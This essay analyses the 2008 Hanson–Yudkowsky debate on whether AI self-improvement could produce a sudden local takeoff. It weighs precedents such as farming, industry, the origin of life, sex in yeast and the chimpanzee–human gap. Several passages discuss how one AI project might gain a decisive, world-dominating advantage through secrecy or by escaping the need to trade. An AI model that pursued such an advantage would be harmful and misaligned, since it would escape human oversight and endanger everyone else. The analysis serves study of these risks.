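Yudkowsky's June 2008 essay distinguished the object level, the thing that gets better, from the meta level, the process that makes it better. His examples of changes to the process included writing and science. In "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism", Hanson read this as a theory of economic history in which writing explained the farming speedup and scientific thinking explained the industrial one. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was overinterpreting him and that he hadn't thought of farming when he listed major innovations.

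He then gave his own reading of it. Evolution gave humans language, causal reasoning and long-range planning. People worked out that sowing seeds produces plants months later, and told their friends and children. In some places, well-nourished foragers gave way to a hundred times as many badly nourished farmers. Farming improved until it produced surplus crops, which tax collectors took, and this led to governments, cities and professional specialists. People in the cities invented writing.

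Farming mattered to Yudkowsky mostly for what it led to. In a later post, "Cascades, Cycles, Insight...", he called it a watershed and traced writing to the debt records that settled farmers needed for repeated trade. He suspected that having one person spend a whole life on a topic was a bigger step than going from one forager to a hundred farmers thinking about it occasionally. He also doubted that a hundred times as many people had produced ideas a hundred times as fast, at least before writing. They would have if, as Kremer assumed, everyone had the same small chance of a useful invention. Yudkowsky thought farming "sets too low a standard" as a benchmark for an invention that might take over the world.

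Hanson thought farming began after people had slowly accumulated ways of managing plants and animals, until they knew enough to live off the plants near one place. He found it implausible that writing had caused farming rather than the reverse, because few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. He guessed that industry came from networks of science-like specialists, which could not form until the farming economy was large and dense enough. He didn't think a scientific way of thinking had caused industry, since it had appeared in many times and places without being of much use. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016), he gave much the same explanation, naming new systems of communication between experts, such as scientific societies, as the primary cause of the industrial revolution, ahead of any particular invention such as the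 steam engine.

The dates support Hanson about writing, which came too late to start the farming speedup. The earliest known writing dates from a little before 3000 BC, several thousand years after people began growing crops. In Hanson's growth model, farming began to dominate around 4900 BC. But Yudkowsky had put writing last in his five steps, so the dates count against the theory Hanson attributed to him, not the one he gave.

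Hanson's better objection was to ask why, if past speedups had no connection with changes to the process that produces improvements, anyone should worry that a future change of that kind would cause one. Yudkowsky answered that he was trying to track how fast people accumulated good designs, not how fast production grew. Knowledge turns into power only at the end of a long process, he argued, and too much happens along the way for production to be a good measure. A better weapon, for example, might leave the population no larger, or even smaller. This defense is reasonable, but it makes his account hard to test against farming and industry, because production and population are most of what anyone can measure.

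The two explanations are more compatible than they appear in the exchange. Yudkowsky thought farming mattered because it could feed specialists, and Hanson thought networks of specialists had led to industry. When Yudkowsky raised specialization again in November, Hanson said it had "more promise" than writing as a main cause of the farming speedup, though he still found it hard to see. Networks that let experts exchange ideas also change how people find improvements, so Hanson's explanation of industry gives some support to Yudkowsky's view that such changes are especially powerful. Hanson allowed that this was probably true, other things being equal.

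Yet the same explanation supports Hanson's position on local takeoff. If only a large, dense economy could support the network, no single workshop could have started industry. Hanson drew a similar lesson for AI, arguing that a machine able to change how it thinks would not automatically have the wisdom to make useful changes.

### How far farmers replaced foragers

If information about farming leaked easily, foragers should often have learned to farm from their neighbors. Archaeologists long disagreed about whether farming spread across Europe mainly as an idea or migrating farmers brought it. Researchers have since compared the DNA of ancient foragers and farmers and found that migrating farmers brought it to most of Europe.

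Summarizing earlier studies, *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (Olalde, Altena and colleagues, 2026) reports that newcomers replaced 70–100% of local ancestry between 6500 and 4000 BC. The newcomers descended from farmers in western Anatolia, now part of Turkey, and mixed with the local foragers. *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe* gives the typical result as about 80% farmer and 20% forager ancestry, with the forager share rising over time as farming communities absorbed the remaining foragers.

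LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, estimated how often foragers learned to farm. They simulated individual farmers and foragers who moved around a map of Europe, had children, competed for food and died. They varied the rate at which foragers picked up farming from nearby farmers and compared the resulting ancestry with that of 618 people who lived in Europe during the Neolithic, the period of its first farmers. The best match was a rate of about 0.1% a year, meaning that about one farmer in a thousand at the frontier converted one forager each year. Learning sped up the spread of farming by only about 0.5%.

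This figure is a model estimate and, if anything, too high, because it attributes all surviving forager ancestry to learning, when intermarriage would have had much the same effect. In an earlier, simplified version of the map, rates above 0.3% a year pushed farmer ancestry below half across most of the landscape. A modest amount of copying would thus have left many more forager descendants than the DNA shows. On this evidence, European farmers were much less "leaky" than Hanson supposed.

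Farmers seem mostly to have settled land that foragers used little, and then to have outnumbered and absorbed them, which need not have involved conquest. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, fit a similar model to 67 ancient genomes from the route between Anatolia and central Europe. They estimated that farmers were about five times as numerous as foragers and that the two groups competed for only about a fifth of their resources. Mixing was rare when farmers first arrived and increased over roughly 1,750 years, though the data are compatible with anything from 50 to 3,400 years.

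The pattern also varied widely by region. *Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia* describes a boundary from the Black Sea to the Baltic, with the large shift to farmer ancestry on its western side. *Paleogenomic Evidence for Multi-generational Mixing between Neolithic Farmers and Mesolithic Hunter-Gatherers* reports that the Baltic region changed to farming gradually, with little or no ancestry from incoming farmers. Olalde and colleagues found that people in the wetlands around the lower Rhine and Meuse kept about 50% forager ancestry for three thousand years longer than in most of Europe. All 43 of the early and middle Neolithic men they could check had male-line ancestry typical of foragers, while most of the female lines came from farmers. The most likely explanation is that forager communities took in farmer women, who brought knowledge of farming with them.

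North Africa offers a further contrast. *High continuity of forager ancestry in the Neolithic of the eastern Maghreb* (Lipson, Ringbauer and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among nine ancient people from Tunisia and Algeria, the later ones still had mostly local forager ancestry. The sample is small, and the locals had adopted only part of the new economy. At the main site, archaeologists have found bones of domesticated animals (cattle, and sheep or goats) but no domesticated plants.

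Hanson's argument is stronger for the region where farming began. As LaPolice and colleagues point out, farming arose at several centers in the Fertile Crescent, among genetically distinct peoples, and foragers in Anatolia adopted it themselves. After farming had spread among neighbors for a while, the descendants of these Anatolian foragers carried it into Europe. No single founding group took all the gains, which resembles Hanson's picture of Britain and Western Europe, except that the outsiders lost most of their share of the later population and not just some of their relative income.

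Olalde and colleagues also found that after 2500 BC, migrants who used Bell Beaker pottery replaced 90–100% of the earlier farmer ancestry in Britain. Both populations farmed, so a large change in ancestry doesn't by itself show that the newcomers had a new growth mode.

### Britain, Western Europe and everyone else

Economic history supports Hanson's example fairly well. In Angus Maddison's widely used estimates, British income per head was about 1.4 times the Western European average in 1820, 1.6 times in 1870, and 1.4 times again in 1913. Over the same period, the Western European average went from about twice that of Asia outside Japan to about five times. So Britain, where the industrial revolution started, extended its lead over its neighbors only temporarily, while Western Europe gained a large and lasting lead over much of the world.

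The gap kept growing long afterward. The economist Lant Pritchett estimated that the ratio between incomes in the richest and poorest countries rose about fivefold from 1870 to 1990. Farming had produced no comparable gap. Under the Malthusian conditions in Kremer's model, better techniques increased population rather than income per head, and LaPolice and colleagues note that researchers associate early farming with poorer nutrition and more disease. Judged by income per head, the early adopters of industry gained far more than the early adopters of farming.

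Readers raised the same difficulty under Hanson's June post. One objected that inequality was greater than ever. Hanson replied that this was mainly because the richest had become so much richer while the poorest remained at subsistence level. He added that he meant a more drastic kind of inequality, in which one group wipes out the others.

By that standard, the gains shrank between farming and industry. Farmer ancestry took about 2,800 years to spread from the Balkans to Denmark, or about three doublings of the farming economy and 110 generations. By Hanson's count, the industrial economy has doubled about ten times, in only about eight generations, and the British have not replaced the French or the Chinese. European settlers did displace native peoples across much of the Americas, but that began well before industry. The British settlement of Australia is a clearer exception because it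 began in 1788, after the industrial revolution had started. Countries such as Japan and South Korea later copied industrial methods and became rich, as Hanson's second reason would predict.

But this comparison also suggests that the British failed to outbreed the rest of the world largely because the period covered so few generations. Eight generations would have given them little chance to do so even if they had kept every industrial secret. This is the one of Hanson's three reasons that he thought might not apply to the next speedup, and the one that machine copying would most directly reverse.

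What Hanson called "moderate" inequality could also include a great deal of domination. He wrote that a nation leading in emulations might "dominate the world as much as Britain" once had, and the British Empire at its height, around 1920, ruled about a quarter of the world's people. Yudkowsky feared something much worse, but people deciding how worried to be about the next transition would probably want to consider both possibilities.

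### What might be different about AI

Yudkowsky's main objection was that the same kind of brain had done the inventing throughout. Farming put many more brains to work, he said, but did not change them much. In "The Weak Inside View", he made the same point about Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips. The statistics all came from "human neurons running at the same speed", and better-designed minds running a million times faster ought to speed progress up. Likewise, the transitions to farming and industry cannot show what happens when the inventors themselves change.

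This objection seems right, and it weakens any precise extrapolation from the two transitions. It does less damage to Hanson's case against a local takeoff, since a million faster minds could belong to one project or to a thousand competing ones. Hanson expected such objections. In his June post, he wrote that people usually justify an inside view by explaining why the present case is exceptional, and he recommended "a wary open mind" toward these explanations. His advice is sensible, but it doesn't show that a particular explanation is wrong.

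Secrecy challenges his second reason more directly. Anyone could watch a farmer sow seeds, and a competent engineer could take a machine apart. Britain restricted the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery well into the nineteenth century, yet its textile technology still reached the United States and continental Europe. A reader of *Outside View of Singularity* pointed out that AI developers could keep their code on their own servers, where outsiders would find it extremely hard to reverse engineer.

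Carl Shulman made a related point in November, replying to Hanson's scenario for emulations. He said that organizations commonly keep technical secrets for at least a few months, and that armed forces have kept many for much longer when the people involved supported the cause. The atomic bomb project had failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union, partly because many nuclear scientists sympathized with communism, but had more success keeping them from the Nazis. Hanson answered that he had claimed only that human projects leak far more than early humans leaked to chimpanzees, not that people can't keep secrets.

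That is surely true, but even a briefly kept secret could be worth a great deal in a fast-growing economy. If the economy doubled every two weeks, it would double more than six times during a three-month lead, growing about 90-fold. Hanson assumed that a pioneer's lead shrinks in proportion to the doubling time. It might, if rivals also work at machine speed, but the time it takes to steal a design or hire away an engineer might not shrink at all.

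According to Open Philanthropy, Hanson argued in 2016 that European innovations spread because Europeans still had to trade with people who were better at other things. He thought an AI could gain a decisive advantage only if it did not need to cooperate or trade with anyone to reach its goals, which he considered unlikely. This is the right condition to examine, but trade may also offer weaker protection than he suggested. Indian merchants, for example, had dealt with the British East India Company for about 150 years when it took control of Bengal.

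## The first replicator and Yudkowsky's series of optimization processes

Yudkowsky looked for precedents in biology because he was asking where good designs come from. He thought an AI able to redesign itself would be the third major source of them, after natural selection and human thought, so his list of precedents began with the origin of life.

### Hitting small targets

Yudkowsky used the term "optimization process" for anything that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. In his example, randomly rearranging a car's parts would almost never produce something that rolled, let alone something a traveler would prefer to the original car. A car is therefore very improbable by the traveler's standards, yet factories make cars routinely. The term covers both invention, where the possibilities are designs, and planning, where they are futures.

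Bits put a number on the improbability. Let *p* be the chance that a random draw turns up something at least as good as the object in hand. The object then represents

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

bits of optimization, and each further bit halves the chance. Forty bits means one chance in 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, so anyone relying on luck would need about a trillion samples to find one such object. For a thousand bits the number of samples is about 10<sup>301</sup>, and Yudkowsky did not expect luck to produce anything like that in the whole universe.

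The definition is hard to apply outside simple cases because it needs a list of the possibilities and a ranking of them, and nobody has either for a cat or a steam engine. Yudkowsky admitted that even calling natural selection and humans optimizers was an approximation, since neither has consistent preferences. He used the idea mainly to explain what he was counting. He wrote that Hanson was looking at populations and resource use, while he himself was looking at the production of improbable patterns.

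### The first replicator

In "The First World Takeover", posted on 19 November 2008, Yudkowsky began with the Big Bang and passed quickly over nine billion years in which little happened. How common a kind of thing was depended on how easily it formed by accident and how long it survived. No search process was building on earlier successes, so a long-lived star did not make the next one any more likely to last.

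Then a chemical pattern appeared that made copies of itself. For illustration, Yudkowsky supposed that it had one chance in 10<sup>30</sup> of forming by accident and then made ten billion copies. An observer would then be ten billion times as likely to run into it, which raises the odds to one in 10<sup>20</sup>. He thought the copying errors mattered far more than this increase. A few of the faulty copies replicated better than the original, became common, and produced variants of their own, so each round of trial and error started from the best results of the last.

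On this view, the amount of material life used did not matter. Any mountain on the early Earth probably weighed far more than all the copies of the first replicator. Yudkowsky also imagined someone replacing the first few tons of primitive life with a few dozen cells from the distant future, perhaps an alga, a bacterium and a small roundworm. The mass of life would fall almost to nothing and then recover, but its designs would have advanced by billions of years. A graph of total mass, the nearest biological counterpart to Hanson's graph of world product, would show only a disaster.

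Yudkowsky called the first replicator the first "Black Swan", an event nobody could have foreseen by extending earlier trends. He imagined a disembodied spirit that had watched the universe up to then. It might have understood that things good at copying themselves would become common, but it would have thought the idea of a squirrel insane. Yudkowsky did not claim he would have guessed better himself, and he thought only a causal model detailed enough to reveal the new kind of search would have helped.

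Hanson saw nothing important to dispute in this history. He added that life had more likely than not begun before the Earth formed. When Yudkowsky said he had expected disagreement about interpretation or emphasis, Hanson declined to argue about emphasis.

The word "takeover" is open to objection. Yudkowsky meant that if life eventually spreads among the stars, the fate of the universe will have depended on one small clump of atoms, and a takeover of that kind takes a very long time. By Hanson's dates, natural selection took more than three billion years to get from cells (3.8 billion years ago) to animals (0.6 billion years ago). The origin of life is therefore a poor precedent for a takeoff lasting days or months.

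The first replicator looks like a better precedent for one small thing outgrowing everything else, but both men explained its success in ways that may not apply to AI. Yudkowsky wrote that the question of sharing or trading improvements never arose, because the first replicator had no partners outside its own line of descent. Hanson saw life's vast lead over nonlife as a case of innovations that could hardly leak at all. Nonliving matter can't copy life's innovations, but an AI project would start out among rival projects and billions of people, some of whom could copy, buy or steal its ideas.

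Yudkowsky also thought it unlikely that earlier replicators had arisen and failed, because if they formed that easily, life would already be abundant among the stars. But all living things could share one ancestor even if life had started several times. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways an event can look unique without having been improbable. Other lineages may have died out without a trace, or the first arrival may have occupied the niche and kept later ones out. Life may even have destroyed the conditions for its own origin, since photosynthesis filled the atmosphere with oxygen. If so, the first replicator was less improbable than Yudkowsky supposed, but coming first gave it an even greater advantage.

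The break may also have been less sharp than a story about one molecule suggests. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, explains that new systems of inheritance tend to start out able to pass on only a few types, and that the vast space of possible designs opens up later. Early copying was also so inaccurate that selection could maintain only single genes, which then competed with one another. Yudkowsky allowed that the first replicator might have been a loop of chemicals that each helped the next to form, which he called a catalytic hypercycle. Szathmáry considers this use of the term a recurring error, because the members of a true hypercycle already copy themselves as well as helping one another. He argues that simple chemical loops can evolve only to a limited extent, and only inside compartments. So the search that produced squirrels probably needed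 several more inventions after the first self-copying pattern.

None of this affects Yudkowsky's use of the event, because he did not try to derive a growth rate, a date or any other number from it. In a comment under Hanson's post "Abstraction, Not Analogy", he said he would compare the shift to recursive self-improvement only with the dawn of life, and only on the question "How large an event?"

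One reader, commenting on LessWrong's copy of *The First World Takeover*, read it as arguing that studying the present world in detail is futile, since a localized event in some obscure corner may make most of those details irrelevant. The reader thought there was a crucial problem with using this argument against Hanson. One difficulty is that the imagined spirit had never seen a sharp break in history, whereas Hanson's series consists of such breaks and he uses it to forecast another.

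### The protected meta level

Yudkowsky had explained in June, in "Optimization and the Singularity", why he thought nothing since the first replicator was comparable. His argument rests on a distinction between the object level and the meta level. Before humans, cats and butterflies belonged to the object level and natural selection to the meta level. A cat is far more complicated than natural selection, which consists of little more than mutation, recombination and reproduction. Yudkowsky found this unsurprising, because billions of years of optimization produced the cat, while natural selection was an accident that "just started happening one day" in a tidal pool.

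Animal brains play little part in this history. What a cat learns is lost when it dies, and a beaver can't work out how to build a beehive. Human brains are the exception, because people can invent almost any kind of thing and pass their inventions on.

Very little that happens at the object level changes the meta level. A mutation can give an animal sharper claws, but it almost never changes how natural selection works. Scientists make discoveries that lead to further discoveries, but they do it with the same kind of brain the first farmers had. Yudkowsky called the meta level "protected", a term from programming. He compared it to an interpreter, a program that carries out another program's instructions but normally can't be changed by them.

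Yudkowsky named a few exceptions, with cells, DNA and sex having changed natural selection, and writing and science having changed how people think. Sex, for example, added the shuffling of two parents' genes to the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection. Yudkowsky thought a smart programmer would come up with ideas like these in the first ten minutes, yet biologists organize histories of life around them. The human exceptions were less fundamental. The first person to discover Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, could not rewrite their own brain to follow it.

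An AI that could redesign itself down to its machine code would have no protected level of this kind. The laws of physics would still constrain it, but they do none of the optimizing. Yudkowsky called this a break with "the entire past since the first replicator".

It was also his reason for telling Hanson, "You are drawing the wrong graph". Hanson had plotted the process's output against time, and Yudkowsky wanted to plot it against the amount of optimization put in. The choice hardly matters while the meta level stays fixed. A design office that keeps the same staff puts in about the same effort every year, so a chart of its progress by year has the same shape as a chart by effort. But if its products were themselves designers and joined the staff, each year's effort would depend on earlier results, and progress by year would speed up even if an hour of effort achieved no more than before.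 Yudkowsky called this folding the graph in on itself, and he later tried to express it in equations.

To show why the cause of a speedup should matter, Yudkowsky contrasted a self-improving AI with a series of drugs that each added five IQ points. The drugs would barely affect the protected level, and he could believe they would cut the economy's doubling time to about seven years. He thought it made no sense to forecast a one-month doubling time for both. Hanson answered that his estimate was unconditional. He did not think every innovation would produce the same growth rate, but he was unsure which would produce which. He added that neither had claimed that full artificial general intelligence would be the next big innovation, so their forecasts did not obviously conflict. This is a fair defense, though it implies that someone who knew what was coming might be able to improve on the historical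 series.

Nobody had the estimates of optimization power needed to draw Yudkowsky's preferred graph, and he gave no calculation for his seven-year figure. He described the whole argument as "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions.

### Hanson's historical test

In "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism", Hanson tried to derive a measurable prediction from Yudkowsky's theory, which he read as ranking innovations by how much they speed up growth. New dominant processes ranked first (natural selection, then brains with culture, then full artificial general intelligence). Changes behind the protected level, such as cells, sex, writing and science, ranked second, and object-level innovations that opened the way for others ranked third. If this was right, the accelerations that came with natural selection and human culture should have been much larger than all the others.

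Hanson first compared the ranking with five dramatic events in the fossil record. The table lists his dates alongside Yudkowsky's classifications of the same events, from his November reply.

| Event | Hanson's date (billion years ago) | Yudkowsky's classification |
|---|---|---|
| First cells | 3.8 | Opened a rich new area to search; whether they changed evolution itself was "a matter of taste" |
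| Filamentous prokaryotes (simple cells joined in threads) | 3.5 | "Meh, so what" |
| Single-celled eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) | 1.8 | "Meh, so what" |
| Sexual eukaryotes | 1.1 | The clearest example of a change to evolution itself |
| Metazoans (animals) | 0.6 | Opened a huge new area without changing evolution much |

Hanson placed perhaps two of the five in the second rank and none in the first. Human culture, which should have been near the top, was far less noticeable than any of them. He acknowledged that the record was poor and concluded only that the data did not "strongly support" the ranking. LessWrong's *[SEQ RERUN] Eliezer’s Meta-Level Determinism* summarizes the post more bluntly, as finding that the theory is testable and its predictions seem false.

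He then turned to humans, farming and industry, where the data are better. In his growth model the three jumps were similar in size, but the ranking implied that the first should have been much larger than the other two.

Neither comparison is strong enough to refute the ranking. Fossils show when new kinds of body appeared but not how fast evolution was improving them. Natural selection must also have started before there were cells to fossilize, so we shouldn't expect its start to be among the five events. The growth-jump test depends on the human jump, which compares brains with population, and it is hard to know what a ratio between such different quantities means.

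The date when sex first evolved is also uncertain. According to Mills and colleagues, the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes already reproduced sexually. The oldest fossils that look eukaryotic are about 1.65 billion years old, and the oldest from a recognizable living group are about 1.05 billion. The common ancestor may have lived hundreds of millions of years before or after the older fossils. That range is too wide for anyone to check in the fossil record whether evolution sped up once sex appeared.

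### Slope, resources and efficiency

Yudkowsky answered in two posts on 21 November. In "Observing Optimization", he said it had not occurred to him to derive predictions like these, and he called Hanson's attempt virtuous. But he repeated his complaint about using growth as the measure, this time with an example from biology. If a new kind of wolf uses 10% more energy and hunts 20% better, it will outcompete the old kind. Evolution will have found a better design, but if the supply of prey is fixed, the land will support about 9% fewer wolves.

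Biologists had run into the same problem. Before the 1960s, many assumed that evolution made progress and that humans were at its peak. In 1966 George Williams spent most of a chapter questioning the usual measures of that progress. If a frog counts as advanced because its genes must provide for both a tadpole and an adult, then the liver fluke should count as more advanced, since it passes through far more stages, in water, in snails, on grass and finally in sheep. The apparent burst of new animal groups in the Cambrian period may also owe something to hindsight. Yudkowsky recalled one side in a dispute arguing that the groups had not differed so much at the time.

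If sex had improved natural selection, Yudkowsky expected new adaptations to replace old ones faster and genomes to maintain more information despite mutations. Neither effect would leave an obvious mark in the fossil record. He could not decide whether sex should lead to more species, because it speeds up change but also mixes genes throughout a population, which tends to keep the population from splitting.

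In "Life's Story Continues", Yudkowsky divided the speed of optimization into three parts. Slope is how many better designs lie near the present one, and how much better they are. Resources are whatever carries out the search, such as the members of a population or the computing power available to a program. Efficiency is how much searching a given amount of resources can do, which depends on how the optimizer works. Changes to the meta level mostly affect efficiency, so a big object-level innovation can still speed up optimization greatly by improving the slope or adding resources. He thought animals had done this when they opened up the possibilities of specialized cells. Growth could even accelerate without any meta-level change, if each discovery made further discoveries easier.

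Yudkowsky gave one example that researchers could test in a laboratory. He guessed that if small improvements are common and large ones rare, following an exponential distribution, evolution's speed would rise with the logarithm of population size, up to a limit. For example, if each individual tries one mutation, the best of *N* tries averages about ln *N* + 0.58 times the mean benefit. Going from a thousand individuals to a million raises this from about 7.5 to 14.4, so a thousandfold increase in population does not quite double the speed. Under Kremer's assumption about human inventors, the same increase would make progress a thousand times as fast. Yudkowsky said he was only "eyeballing" the mathematics, and he limited the rule to one mode of evolution.

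He also had an explanation for why meta-level changes are so rare in the history of life. To spread, a mutation has to help its carriers almost at once, even if it would benefit the species a thousand generations later. Evolution could therefore have missed many improvements to its own workings that a designer would find quickly, so their absence from the record is not evidence that they would be weak or hard to make. This part of the theory bears on AI because an AI could make such changes on purpose.

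Hanson accepted much of this, agreeing that an innovation's "oomph" depends on far more than whether it is meta, including how much new space it opens to search. The exchange left little of the simple ranking or the test.

### How biologists divide the history of life

Biologists' best-known list of the great changes in evolution has something in common with Yudkowsky's. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry drew it up in 1995, defining major transitions partly as changes in how living things store and transmit information. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* describes these as changes in inheritance that alter how evolution works and what later lineages can evolve, which is close to what Yudkowsky meant by a change to the meta level. The paper also supports his point about immediate benefits. Genes may have joined into chromosomes simply because linked genes compete less with one another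 and reach the same offspring together, but joining radically changed what could evolve next.

The entries themselves match his classification less well. The table compares it with the 1995 list and with Szathmáry's revision of 2015.

| Innovation | Did Yudkowsky count it as meta-level? | 1995 list | 2015 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | Arguably | Yes | Yes |
| DNA and the genetic code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
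| Eukaryotic cells | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes, the clearest case | Yes | Not as a separate entry |
| Multicellular life | No | Yes | Yes |
| Writing and science | Yes | No | No |

Eukaryotic cells are the most awkward case for Yudkowsky. *Early evolution without a tree of life* compares the 1995 list with two others, Nick Lane's list of ten entries and Eugene Koonin's list of six. The origin of eukaryotes is the only entry that appears by name on all three, and Yudkowsky had dismissed it with a "Meh". Szathmáry now treats early sex as a stage in the formation of the eukaryotic cell, so sex, Yudkowsky's best example, and the origin of eukaryotes may have been parts of the same transition.

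These mismatches have limited significance. *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity* calls the major transitions a mixed collection of events with different causes. Some changed how information passes between generations, as language did, while others combined separate organisms into a new kind of individual. Mills and colleagues stress that nobody compiled the lists of transitions to rank innovations by importance or to name the milestones on the way to human intelligence. They mention Hanson among those who had used the lists to name such milestones, in earlier work on how improbable the steps to intelligent life were. The lists therefore can't show which transitions sped evolution up the most, though they do show that the line between object and meta level is hard to draw. Yudkowsky noticed this difficulty when he discussed DNA, remarking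 that "our abstractions are already breaking down".

### Whether sex speeds up evolution

Sex is the best place to look for direct evidence, because researchers can switch it on and off in the laboratory and measure how fast a population adapts. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be surprised to learn it had no effect on the speed of evolution. In 2005, three years before the debate, Matthew Goddard and colleagues had compared ordinary yeast with a strain they had altered to prevent it from reproducing sexually. The two did equally well in comfortable conditions. Live Science's *Survival Skills* reports that when food was short, the sexual yeast had a growth rate of 94% and the asexual yeast 80%.

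Gray and Goddard (2012), in *Sex enhances adaptation by unlinking beneficial from detrimental mutations*, ran a longer version of the comparison. They deleted two genes from the asexual yeast so that it went through the same cycles of starvation as the sexual yeast but could not recombine its genes. Some populations lived in a mild environment at 30°C, and others in a harsh one, salty water at 37°C. After about 300 generations and 11 rounds of sex, neither the sexual nor the asexual populations had measurably improved in the mild environment. In the harsh environment, the sexual populations ended up about 59% fitter than the asexual ones, as measured by competition with their ancestors. The harsh-environment data were very noisy. There were at most three populations of each type, fitness rose and fell during the experiment, and one sexual population died out so often that the researchers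 abandoned it.

McDonald, Rice and Desai published a more detailed experiment in 2016. They kept six sexual and twelve asexual populations of yeast for about 1,000 generations, with the sexual ones mating every 90 generations. The sexual populations adapted significantly faster, and the researchers could see why by sequencing DNA from some of the populations along the way. In an asexual population, a good mutation is stuck with whatever else is in the same genome. Good mutations in different individuals compete, so some are lost, and bad mutations spread when they share a genome with a very good one. Sex breaks up these combinations. The researchers found harmful mutations that became permanent in the asexual populations, but none that did in the sexual ones.

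Goddard, in *Sex accelerates adaptation*, called this the "long-awaited confirmation" of the classic theory but also listed the study's limits. The yeast had one copy of each chromosome, where most sexual species have two, and they lived in a simple environment. The study mainly tracked changes to single letters of DNA. The result also doesn't explain how sex began. One theory is that parasitic genes promoted cell fusion because it helped them spread. Such an origin would fit Yudkowsky's view that evolution improves its own workings only by accident.

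Other experiments mostly agree, with some complications. In *Evolthon*, a contest in which laboratories tried to evolve microbes that grow well in the cold, the three fittest yeast strains all came from teams that had used mating. But those teams had crossed the contest strain with wild yeasts, so sex also brought in useful variation from elsewhere. *Experimental Evolution in Tetrahymena* reports that sex helped populations of this single-celled pond organism adapt as they spread into new territory, but hindered them when migrants kept arriving from the old territory with genes unsuited to the new one.

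These results are good evidence that changing the process of evolution can speed up adaptation. They also give some support to Yudkowsky's separation of slope from efficiency. In the comfortable environment there were few improvements to find, so a better method of finding them made no difference. But the results also fit Hanson's argument that innovations at the meta level need not be especially powerful. The measured effects are useful advantages over some hundreds of generations, far smaller than the 150-fold jumps in his growth series. This comparison is very loose, however, because yeast fitness and economic growth are such different quantities.

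### What could count against the theory

Hanson told Yudkowsky that if he couldn't connect his abstractions to the historical record, he needed other data to connect them to. Yudkowsky replied that this depended on how much he wanted to derive from the abstractions. He said that forecasting an exponential curve and its doubling time requires a close fit to the data, but that he wanted to ask only easy questions, comparable to whether to expect rabbit fossils from before the Cambrian.

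Parts of the theory meet that standard. A finding that sex made no difference to how fast populations adapt would have counted against it, and the guess about population size is specific enough to be proved wrong. But the theory is very flexible as an account of history. It has three adjustable quantities, none of them measured independently, so Yudkowsky could explain almost any large event after the fact by slope, resources or efficiency. He already knew how important each of Hanson's five events had turned out to be when he categorized them. Hanson's series of growth rates is crude, but it commits him to numbers that can turn out wrong.

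Yudkowsky's main question about AI was also harder than the one about rabbits. He wanted to know whether the curves of optimization fall within the narrow range that would allow a smooth, gradual takeoff, but he had not measured their shape. His later technical report on the subject, reprinted in the debate book, includes a section on the returns to cumulative selection pressure in evolution, and its final section is headed "An Open Problem".

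Even perfect data on the historical cases could not have settled the matter, because Yudkowsky's prediction was about a process that keeps changing itself, and by his own account nothing of that kind had ever happened. Cells, sex and writing each changed a process that then ran in its new form for a very long time.

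## The gap between chimpanzees and humans

The rise of humans is the only event on both men's lists. Hanson counted it as one of several growth jumps of similar size. Yudkowsky considered it the only known case in which better brains, and not just new uses for the same brains, had transformed the world. Chimpanzees are the natural comparison because they are among our closest living relatives and still use simple tools such as sticks and stone hammers. There are at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees alive today, compared with more than eight billion people.

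### Two inferences from the same facts

Yudkowsky used the same few facts in several posts. The human brain has around four times the volume of a chimpanzee's and is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. The prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is important for planning, is about six times as large as expected. Yet humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, and their lineages separated only a few million years ago.

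He inferred from these facts that evolution had not hit diminishing returns in improving brains, at least up to the human level. He also suggested, with much less confidence, that general intelligence might have a threshold beyond which a mind suddenly becomes far more powerful.

Yudkowsky's "Recursive Self-Improvement" treated natural selection as a search of roughly constant strength. If better brains had become steadily harder to find, each advance should have taken longer than the last. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*, and human intelligence did not require a hundred times a chimpanzee's computing power or a thousand times as many genes. Yudkowsky concluded that returns had probably been accelerating slightly. If a blind search met no slowdown on the way to human intelligence, he saw little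 reason to expect one in Good's loop of self-improving machines, where the design is deliberate.

In "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky extended the argument to computing power. Brains in the human line had grown about fivefold in five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. He warned that such biological analogies are "always fraught". Humans might have little more raw power than chimpanzees and waste less of it, in which case another sixfold increase might not produce anything superhuman.

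Yudkowsky discussed the threshold in the same post and called the evidence for it "only a light suggestion". In its favor, human and chimpanzee brains have much the same anatomy, and he thought human tools had suddenly become more sophisticated a few tens of thousands of years ago. Against it, a few million years is long enough for many complex changes, so the gap might be the sum of those changes rather than the effect of one last part. He also allowed that the comparison might not apply to AIs that people build. In "Underconstrained Abstractions", he said that relying only on the threshold would have made a simpler story, but that he had several independent reasons to expect a sudden rise.

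The two inferences are compatible, because ability could improve steadily while its effects increase suddenly. But they need separate evidence, since someone could accept that evolution improved brains without slowing down and still expect AI to pass the human level gradually.

### A forecast made before humans

In *Surprised by Brains*, a dialogue he posted in November 2008, Yudkowsky imagined how the gap would have looked in advance. Two observers who have watched the universe without ever seeing an intelligence, "including, somehow, themselves", argue about what the newly evolved humans might do with language. Believer expects many brains, building on each other's work, to design complicated things much faster than evolution can. Skeptic supposes that this means 50% faster, and calculates that brains would need another eight billion years to catch up.

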